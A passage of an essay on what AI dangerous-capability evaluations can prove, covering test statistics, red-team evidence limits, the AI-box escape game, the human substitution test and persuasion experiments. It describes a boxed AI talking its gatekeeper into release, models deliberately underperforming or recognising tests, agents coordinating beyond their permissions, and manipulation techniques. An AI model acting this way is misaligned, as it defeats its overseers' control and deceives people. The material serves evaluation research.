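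Tests for dangerous knowledge often show more when a system fails than when it succeeds. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence considers whether an AI system could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. Leading systems had answered difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who could look things up, but the essay argues that this did not show they could guide someone through the laboratory work. On a harder test of troubleshooting experiments, systems at the time did much worse than PhD-level researchers. The essay treats this result as fairly reassuring, since a system that can't troubleshoot experiments probably can't teach a novice to carry them out. It concludes that these tests have a "weird one-directionality", because a system that fails is probably safe but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous.

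A failure can prove more than a success on some tests, although the common claim that a success proves more can be right about others. If a dangerous system would pass the troubleshooting test 95% of the time and a harmless one half the time, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.9, while a failure divides them by 10. But the 95% assumes good elicitation, and the essay notes that the human experts in the troubleshooting study could use tools while the AI systems could not. If tools would have made a large difference, the failure was much less reassuring than it looked.

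The essay proposes a test that a harmless system would be unlikely to pass, which would make a success more convincing. Non-experts would each have about three months and $50,000 to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. If many more people succeeded with the AI, it would be hard to argue that the system had merely memorised facts. The test would cost far more than a set of questions, which is one reason evaluators usually use easier tests.

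A success can also mislead if something other than ability produced it. A volunteer might have signed the petition anyway, a judge may have scored a reply wrongly, or a system may have seen the answer during training. Even rare false successes can matter if the system was very unlikely to have the ability in the first place.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives a medical example of this. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The screening programme had tested about 13,000 babies before her without a positive result. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it gave one in every 13,000 healthy babies, her result multiplied the odds that she had the disorder by 13,000, but the probability was still only 4.9%. Smith and colleagues estimated 5.3%, and follow-up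 tests showed that she was healthy.

An evaluator of persuasion has a similar problem, though usually with less extreme numbers. In the petition example, the evaluator assumed that a below-human system would get 5% of people to sign. If 20% of people sign no matter who asks, a signature multiplies the odds of "far above human" against "below human" by less than 5, instead of 19. The evaluator can measure how many people sign anyway by asking some volunteers to sign without trying to persuade them. Barnett and Thiergart's word "conclusively" is therefore too strong for a single signature, though it may be reasonable for a task that a system could hardly complete by accident, such as breaking into a well-protected computer.

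### What a run of failures can rule out

If a system fails every time, the evaluator can still put an upper bound on its success rate. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is approximately 3/n, which gives the upper bound at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it in a 1983 medical paper. For example, if a chatbot fails to win a donation from any of 300 volunteers, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate with similar people is below 1%.

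This limit can be much higher than people expect. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. Yet the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series.

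The rule of three gives an upper limit, and people go wrong when they use that limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that when regulators use the rule, some side effects that nobody observed in the trials can appear more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old risk, although the only new evidence was favourable.

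Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend starting from what is already known. Someone who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would be 95% sure that it was below 0.11% after these 167 patients. An evaluator of AI systems could similarly start from the previous model's results. But this assumes that the new model is not much more able than the old one, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

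### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, extends the same mathematics to calculate, before a test begins, how much the evaluator could learn from it. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the most that one result could multiply or divide the odds, given the number of trials the testers can run. Each direction has its own ceiling. Showing that a model is acceptable depends on the ceiling for reassuring results, which a fixed set of prompts reaches when none of them produces harm.

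Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model has a high rate of harmful output or that it has a lower, acceptable one. If all n prompts are harmless, the likelihood ratio for the high rate against the low rate is:

((1 − high rate) / (1 − low rate))^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful outputs at a rate of one per thousand prompts or at half that rate. A clean result, with no harmful outputs, has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate over the lower, so the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by nearly 14, and its chance falls to about 7%. A clean result on the same prompts can therefore be much weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones.

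If the high rate is 0.001, a single harmful output in 520 prompts would multiply the odds by 1.54, making it stronger evidence than a clean result. Kaur calculates that the two are equally strong when the high rate is about 0.0013. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger, so an evaluator does not always learn more from finding one failure than from finding none.

At higher rates, however, a single harmful output can be evidence that the model is acceptable. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs if the model were unsafe and between two and three if it were acceptable. Seeing only one therefore favors the lower rate and divides the odds of the higher one by about 7. Kaur notes that this reversal occurs once the higher rate passes about 0.27%. Beyond that point, both a clean result and a single harmful output favor the lower rate, and the clean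 result outweighs the other only in being more reassuring.

The number of prompts an evaluator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the rates. Suppose a regulator thinks the two hypotheses equally likely and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. Before release, the regulator should then want a result that divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. If the low rate is again half the high one, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts when the high rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

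These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts. If each group has 25 prompts and the correlation between results within a group is 0.1, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Evaluators can also get stronger evidence without running a larger test. Kaur shows that the value of a testing procedure depends on how much its likely results differ between unsafe and acceptable models. Suppose a team of expert testers would get harmful output from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. A fixed set of prompts with harm rates of 0.001 for the unsafe model and 0.0005 for the acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. However, a high success rate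 against unsafe models is not enough to make a procedure useful. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five separate failed campaigns would be less reassuring than one failure when that rate is 10%.

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if the testers send a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot makes forty arguments to one volunteer in a long conversation and persuades them of nothing, that counts as one failure.

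Kaur's main results concern how often a model produces harm, and applying them to ability is an inference. The algebra is the same if an evaluator replaces the two harm rates with the success rates of a capable and an incapable system, but those rates are hard to find. Kaur suggests measuring one of them on a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. An evaluator testing for persuasion at the level of a good human negotiator might find such a model, or use the negotiator instead. No positive control exists for persuasion far above human level, so the evaluator can calculate a likelihood ratio only by guessing how such a system would perform.

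Kaur briefly discusses capability and argues that a run of n failures has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is" because successes would be rare even for a capable system. This is true only if the evaluator makes too few attempts to expect a success. If a capable system succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it would fail 520 times in a row 59% of the time, but 5,000 times in a row only 0.7% of the time. After 5,000 straight failures, an evaluator who trusted the one-in-a-thousand figure would have good evidence that the capability was absent.

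Evaluators often have no reliable figures. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Two reviewers asked how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim it supported were true. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the results were not directly useful to the review.

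### Three questions about the same result

People often disagree about what a result proves because they are asking different questions. One person may want to know whether a system can do something at all, another how often it does it, and a third how far its ability exceeds the level of the test. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence from 100 independent persuasion attempts of equal difficulty. The last column uses the simple formula from item response theory.

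| Successes out of 100 | Can it do this at all? | How often? | Ability compared with the task's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not shown | Less than 3% | At least 3.5 units below |
| 1 | Yes, unless the success was false | 0.03% to 5.4% | About 3 to 8 units below |
| 50 | Yes | 40% to 60% | Within about 0.4 units |
| 100 | Yes | More than 97% | At least 3.5 units above, with no upper limit |

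One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something, so further attempts are useful mainly if the first ones fail. For this reason, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. With a few long, realistic tasks, evaluators can also step in when something irrelevant stops the system, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots). Stepping in would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. The paper describes the aim as finding an "upper bound", meaning the best performance that anyone can get from the system. A success found this way still gives only a lower bound on ability, since someone else might get more from the system.

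Whether one success demonstrates a capability also depends on how capability is defined. Carro and colleagues cite a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would *reliably* succeed when it tried. By that standard, the system's one success in 100 shows that success is possible, but not that the system has the capability.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when an evaluator can conclude that a system's success rate is below a chosen threshold. They find that several widely cited evaluations included too few attempts to support their negative conclusions at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. They also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after each attempt and stops once it is high or low enough to support a conclusion. If the capability is absent, this test needs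 up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a test of fixed length.

Repeating a task helps least when the evaluator wants to know how far a system's ability exceeds the task's difficulty. If the system succeeds 1,000 times out of 1,000, the evaluator can raise the lower bound on its ability from 3.5 units above the task's difficulty to about 5.8, but a perfect score still gives no upper limit. The evaluator needs a harder task, which in persuasion means finding people who are harder to persuade, or a substitute for them.

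## Weak stand-ins for a stronger persuader, target or judge

Evaluators often cannot use the people or systems a test calls for, so they use stand-ins. A human might play the part of a future AI system, a paid volunteer might replace a wary bank official, or a student might mark transcripts that need an expert. If the stand-in is less able than the party it replaces, the result may not carry over to the real case. This is the *weak-proxy problem*. What an evaluator can still conclude depends on whether the stand-in replaces the persuader, the target or the judge.

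Suppose a human debater stands in for a future AI system that is more persuasive. If the debater talks a guard into opening a door, the AI system could probably do it too. If the guard refuses, the evaluator learns something about the debater but almost nothing about the AI system.

If an AI system fails to persuade a weak target despite trying, it will probably fail with a stronger one too, but success with the weak target does not show that it would succeed with the stronger one. For example, a system that tries and fails to get a signature from easygoing volunteers is unlikely to get one from a suspicious official. If the volunteers do sign, the official may still refuse.

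The weaker target isn't always obvious. Volunteers know that somebody is studying them, so they may be more guarded than a person who thinks they have made a friend online. If so, a system that fails with the volunteers might still succeed with that person. But a warning may not make people more resistant. The researcher David Rand told Nieman Lab that a chatbot changed people's minds about conspiracy theories just as well when they knew it would try. The target's attitude can matter more than a warning. In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), language models played a prisoner and a guard, and the prisoner was more likely to get what it wanted from a respectful guard than from an abusive one.

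If a weak judge catches the system in a lie, and someone confirms that it was a lie, a better judge would probably have caught it too. But if the weak judge notices nothing, a better judge might still find a lie.

### The AI-box experiment

The best-known test with a weak persuader is a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, first played in 2002. Some people had proposed keeping a dangerous AI system in a "box", a sealed computer from which it could only talk to its makers. Yudkowsky expected that an AI system far more intelligent than any human would talk its makers into releasing it. Others replied that they could always say no. Yudkowsky had no such system, so he offered to play the part of one himself.

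One player plays the AI and the other plays the *gatekeeper*, who can let the AI out. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper lets the AI out, and otherwise pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, because the release has to be voluntary. The gatekeeper may argue, ignore logic, drop out of character or keep refusing, and has the final say in any dispute about the rules. But the gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up and can't consult friends. The AI player decides the results of any tests in the imaginary world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type "here's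 a cure", and both must treat it as real, but the gatekeeper can still refuse to let the AI out.

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Both let him out. He wrote the detailed protocol only after the second game, although he says he had followed the AI player's rules in both. People later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He explains in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he then stopped because he didn't like who he became when he started to lose.

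Others have played since, including Tuxedage, a member of the LessWrong forum, who lost a first game as the AI in early 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won that September against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won all his earlier games. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes two later losses, in which each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if Tuxedage had won. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes releasing a housemate called Ra, who played the AI, after about four hours, with no money at stake.

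Most winners keep their methods secret, but *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the chat. Playing the AI, pinkgothic argued that confining a thinking being with almost nothing to sense was cruel. Pinkgothic also argued that the isolation would eventually damage the AI's mind, and that its makers might then restart it from a backup, perhaps not for the first time. The gatekeeper, who had not checked the clock, gave in after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the time limit.

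### From a weaker persuader to a stronger one

The argument from these games is that if a human can talk a gatekeeper round, an AI system far better at persuasion can do so too. It rests on three premises:

1. Greater persuasive ability never lowers the chance of success.
2. The gatekeepers in the games resemble the people who would guard a real AI system.
3. The games that people have reported are representative of the games that they have played.

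If the human player fails, we can conclude little about how a more able AI system would do. A player who wins one game in a hundred on average has about a 60% chance of losing fifty games in a row, which might make the gatekeepers look very secure. But by the simple formula from item response theory, an AI system 4.6 units more able than that player would win half its games against the same gatekeepers.

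The main reason to accept the first premise is that a better persuader can do whatever a worse one did. If a human player won by telling a sad story, the AI system could tell the same story, but the story might work only because of who told it. Ra lived with Datawitch, and pinkgothic had spent years playing online role-playing games with the gatekeeper. An AI system in a box might know nothing about its gatekeeper, although Datawitch points out that one with access to a person's old chat logs could know them very well. People may also distrust a machine they have been told is dangerous, even if it says the same things a friend would. And the AI system has to be better at persuasion in particular, since a system could be far better than any human at mathematics and still be a poor persuader.

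A box could also take away some of the AI system's advantages. In the contest with elite debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI system that could send only short, slow messages might therefore be no more persuasive than a skilled human, though skilled humans have sometimes won the AI-box game.

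The premise is reasonable if the AI system has the same information and means of communication as the human player, and if people respond to both in much the same way.

### Whether the gatekeepers resemble real ones

The second premise is harder to defend. A player who lets the AI out loses a small bet or some pride, while a real gatekeeper might believe many lives were at stake. Yudkowsky won both of his games for small sums but only one of three for large ones. This is consistent with higher stakes making people more stubborn, but five games are too few to show it. If the stakes made no difference, three wins placed at random among five games would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

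The players differed in other ways too. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who wanted to contain a superhuman AI in a box and could not imagine it persuading them to release it. He thought the people who offered him thousands of dollars were merely curious. Money is also an imperfect substitute for fear of a disaster. A real gatekeeper who became convinced that the AI was harmless would have a good reason to release it, but a player with $5,000 at stake would still have a reason to refuse.

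The rules also prevent the gatekeeper from taking some obvious precautions. A real gatekeeper could walk away, ask a colleague, or have experts check the cure for cancer. The designers of a real box could require several people to agree before anyone released the AI, and Yudkowsky suggests testing a committee of gatekeepers. One of Tuxedage's opponents, Alexei, negotiated a change that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world. He won, but came to believe he would have lost under the original rules.

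In other respects the game is easier for the gatekeeper than real life would be. Datawitch notes that a player has to hold out for only two hours, whereas guarding a real AI would be a full-time job. The AI player also cannot escape another way, such as by copying itself to another computer. But a commenter on Datawitch's post compares the game to prisons, where inmates can talk to their guards every day and almost never persuade them to open the door.

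A gatekeeper's change of mind doesn't have to last. In the discussion of Tuxedage's win, SoundLogic wrote that after some thought he no longer stood by his decision to let the AI out. He could safely reconsider because it was a game, but the release of a real AI system might be impossible to reverse.

If the people playing gatekeeper were easier to persuade than real gatekeepers would be, the games had both a weak persuader and a weak target. A success might then not predict what would happen with a real AI system and gatekeeper, because the real gatekeeper would be harder to persuade, and a failure might not either, because the AI system might be more persuasive than the human player. A human's win is the strongest evidence about a real AI system when the gatekeeper is at least as hard to persuade as a real one.

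### Whether the reported games are representative

Nobody knows how many games people have played. People may be more likely to report a game the AI player won, because it makes a more surprising story than one in which the gatekeeper said no for two hours. One commenter on Datawitch's post, who had won as the gatekeeper, suspected that people often don't report such games. Suppose AI players win one game in fifty and people have played 200 games. If all four winners but only four of the losers wrote about their games, AI players would appear to win half the time.

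Tuxedage thought in 2013 that AI players had lost nearly all of their games, and that gatekeepers should win by default. Another commenter on Datawitch's post offered to play as the gatekeeper and bet $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. An AI player who could win more than one game in eleven would profit on average, but the commenter predicted that nobody would accept.

Even the reported wins are hard to interpret because the transcripts are secret. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that he did not want people to read them and decide that they would not have been convinced. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't rule out that a gatekeeper took a bribe or agreed to lose. The AI player might also have won with an argument that works only in a game, for example that a win would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky also reported two losses, which is some evidence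 that he did not arrange his wins, since someone faking results would have had little reason to report losses.

Players and observers have suggested ways to check the results without ending the secrecy. Hal Finney proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, to show how determined the gatekeeper was. A reader of the chat between Tuxedage and SoundLogic confirmed that it followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for Tuxedage's game against an anonymous opponent.

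For the published game, pinkgothic also found an outside reviewer, who accepted the win but had doubts about the scenario the players had agreed on. In it, the gatekeeper led a project with competent staff, which might have made him more willing to trust the AI. One reader, entirelyuseless, commented "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here", at least if worried that the AI might be unfriendly. Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid this kind of reaction. But the same reader thought somebody would release a real AI anyway.

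An evaluator therefore can't tell from the reported games how often a human can win. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a fair sample of his own ability, three wins in five would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### An answer to "nobody could persuade me"

The third premise matters less if the games are only meant to show that persuasion is possible. In another message from July 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that their purpose was to refute people who could not imagine an AI convincing them against their will. One counterexample refutes the claim that a determined person can always say no, whether AI players win three games in five or one in five hundred. The win has to be genuine and the gatekeeper has to have been trying to resist, but neither player has to be typical. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

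The games also cast doubt on the confidence people commonly take from being unable to think of an argument that would persuade them. Yudkowsky argues that they have only searched for one and not found it yet. The gatekeeper who played pinkgothic lost after putting his chance of losing at 0%. He also raised his estimate of a real AI system's chance of persuading him from 25% to 90%.

Before playing, the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage put their chances of losing at 2% and less than 1%. Afterwards, both said they had nearly given in, and guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person at least 80% of the time. Those guesses may be too high. Tuxedage wondered whether people who had paid to play were persuading themselves that it had been worth the money.

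The games show that persuasion is possible, but they don't measure how large the risk is. If an AI system succeeded in 1% of independent conversations, it would have a 63% chance of getting out at least once in a hundred conversations. A laboratory could lower this risk by allowing fewer conversations or requiring several people to approve a release. The games are good evidence against relying on one determined gatekeeper, but they don't show that a box is useless.

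### The human substitution test

An evaluator can also use an imaginary human as a stand-in for an AI system. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* proposes checking whether an evaluation would still work if the system were a person who is at least as capable as a competent human, knows that an evaluation may be under way, and may have goals of their own. According to the essay, an evaluation that fails this test works on current AI systems only because they are not yet capable enough to defeat it.

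A language exam works on human translators because they have no reason to hide their ability. Reviewing an adviser's work is less reliable, because the adviser will be more careful during the review. Employers install cameras, divide up duties and carry out audits rather than rely on an honesty test to find out whether employees will steal when nobody is watching. Countries likewise rely on constitutions and term limits instead of testing whether politicians will abuse power.

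The essay concludes that evaluations can measure most abilities but can't establish on their own whether a system is safe to trust. This applies to systems that can recognise a test, may want something different from what the evaluator wants, and can adapt their behaviour to the situation. The essay does not predict that AI systems will misbehave, or say when they will be able to defeat an evaluation.

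Tests for dangerous abilities are difficult because the system may have an incentive to hide the ability being measured. Suppose Google had replaced Gemini 3 Pro in its manipulation study with a skilled con artist who wanted permission to talk to millions of people. The con artist could argue badly on purpose, and Google might conclude that there was no cause for alarm. The essay acknowledges that systems may underperform deliberately and rejects using a measurement of hacking ability to decide whether a system is safe.

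The reasoning is similar to the argument from the AI-box games. If a human could defeat an evaluation, a more capable AI system presumably could too. If a human could not, the AI system still might. This assumes that the AI system has every advantage that the human has, and the essay lists some ways in which evaluating an AI system might be easier:

- Evaluators can inspect an AI system's internal workings, although people have often managed to defeat lie detectors, the nearest human equivalent.
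- They can repeat a test many times without the system remembering earlier attempts.
- They can control what the system knows about its situation more tightly than they could with a person.

It also lists ways in which evaluating an AI system might be harder:

- An AI system might notice signs of a test that a human would miss, such as odd timing or statistical patterns in its inputs.
- Copies of a system might coordinate by leaving traces in an environment that they share. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes AI agents that pooled answers on an obscure German wiki, although their task allowed them only to read the internet.
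- Useful tasks involve many real details, such as past conversations and current events, and a convincing imitation of all of them would be very expensive.

An evaluation that fails on humans can work on an AI system of similar ability because the evaluator can repeat the test many times, so the human substitution test can be too pessimistic. Suppose an employee would steal on one day in a thousand. An employer cannot make the employee live through 3,000 similar days with no memory of the others, but an evaluator can do something close to this with an AI system. If the system stole at the same rate, the evaluator would see at least one theft about 95% of the time. Repetition would not help if the system recognised all 3,000 days as tests and behaved well on every one.

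The table lists valid and invalid inferences for each kind of weak stand-in, assuming that the persuader was trying to succeed and that the stand-in differs from the real party only in being less able or easier to persuade.

| Weak stand-in | Valid inference | Invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader: a human plays a stronger AI system | The human persuaded the gatekeeper, so the AI system probably could too | The human failed, so the AI system would fail |
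| Target: an easygoing volunteer replaces a wary official | The AI system failed with the volunteer, so it would probably fail with the official | The AI system persuaded the volunteer, so it would persuade the official |
| Judge: a layperson replaces an expert | The layperson found a real lie or error, so an expert would probably find it too | The layperson found nothing wrong, so an expert would find nothing wrong |

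## What persuasion experiments show

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from online volunteers paid a few pounds to chat with a model. They stand in for the voters, investors and officials whom people worry about. The experiments measure fairly precisely how much a short conversation sways these volunteers, but they provide much weaker evidence about anyone with a reason to resist.

Early studies mostly compared written messages. In 2024, for example, Anthropic tested arguments by its model Claude 3 Opus against arguments by people. The larger studies since then have used live conversations.

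### Short conversations about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model arguing for one side, and rated the statement again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Participants earned their fee after two rounds whatever they concluded, so they risked nothing by changing their minds. They stayed for nine minutes on average.

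A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.8 more points of opinion change. Among commercial models, size made no clear difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

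They also tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, they trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made no detectable difference. In the second, they trained a "reward model" on some 56,000 conversations to predict how a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

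Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it information about the person it was trying to persuade added 0.4 points. With the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal information, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. An evaluator who tested only an average set-up would have missed about 40% of the best combination's estimated effect, and someone may yet find a better one.

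Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite about training. They gave 835 Americans texts on ten issues. Training a small Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, while a further stage, which taught it to prefer the better of two arguments, added only 0.03. The researchers had first trained the small model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, so its starting point was unusual. Texts by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than a neutral text. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error on these comparisons is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and an evaluator who had seen only this study might have concluded that GPT-4 could not persuade anyone.

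### AI systems against human persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The choice of model, format and topic together accounted for 82% of that variation, although with so few estimates some of that fit is probably luck. The average combines models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of the 12 estimates came from single messages instead of conversations, so it doesn't describe any system that a developer would be testing today.

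Newer models are more persuasive than people in live conversation. The experiment that compared AI with elite debaters also included four other groups of human persuaders. It measured every persuader's effect against a comparison group that chatted with GPT-4o about a nonpolitical topic.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 |
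| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI to practise against | 9.7 |
| AI systems | A prompt to supply information | 13 to 14 |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the lead extended to donations. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. The experiment measured an action that cost people money, but never more than £1.

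### Manipulation in three domains

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, covered more countries and more kinds of decision. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third of the participants read flashcards that favoured one side. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest talked to the model after researchers had told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

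Afterwards, the researchers asked participants for commitments. Participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, which cost them nothing, and could then give up or risk some of a bonus worth at most about $3. The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the flashcards.

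| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, among those who started on the other side | 49% / 31% | 65% / 35% | 55% / 46% |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 40% / 34% | 20% / 17% | 21% / 20% |
| Gave up or risked money | 15% / 12% | 62% / 52% | 11% / 10% |

In each domain, the model's lead over the flashcards was much larger for opinions than for commitments. Of the six differences in commitments, only those for petitions and investments were statistically significant.

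The results also depend on the comparison group. On health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the flashcards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health flashcards may have been unusually convincing because they imitated customer reviews, and that safety training may have made the model dull on medical subjects. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. An upper bound from one domain or country may therefore not hold in another.

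More frequent manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers asked for such techniques, and 8.8% when they did not, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and attacks on an out-group with more. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a model may appeal to guilt when somebody is already resisting. The counts are also rough, because they were made by a language model whose agreement with experts on a small sample was only slightly better than chance. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate did increase some effects, so frequency is relevant, but evaluators can't use it as a substitute for measuring success.

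### Simulated targets and counted attempts

Experiments like these take money, time and ethical approval. Evaluators can't let a model try to persuade real people to commit violence or hand over their savings. Many developers therefore test the model on a simulated target, usually another language model. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, for example, the tested model plays a con artist and a second model decides whether to donate.

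If such tests all measured persuasive ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models and found that they did not. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but these are the models whose persuasive ability developers most need to know.

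Part of the disagreement came from refusals, which the researchers scored as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of one game, in which a model has to make the target say a codeword without noticing. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when the researchers asked it to argue for false claims, it corrected them 64% of the time. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated target 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. It may have argued only for the more plausible falsehoods, which would inflate that figure. Even so, its low overall score on that test reflects its tendency to refuse and is weak evidence about its ability.

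Simulated targets also change how the tested system behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their volunteers with a model playing the user, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's replies containing manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. Nobody has shown that the same arguments persuade both a model playing a sceptic and a real sceptic. Dementaviciute and colleagues got similar rankings with a different simulated target, with correlations of about 0.8 on two tests, but that shows only that the two models respond similarly.

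Another substitute is to count attempts to persuade, whether or not they work. The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which appeared in August 2025, gives a model a position to argue and a message from a user who rejects it, then records whether the model tries to persuade the user. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts such as murder and trafficking. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, compared with 35% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to 25% when the researchers had it reason for longer.

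This test can cover subjects that no ethics committee would allow with volunteers, and developers can use it to check whether a model's refusals work. But it scores clumsy and brilliant attempts the same, so the score gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on ability.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

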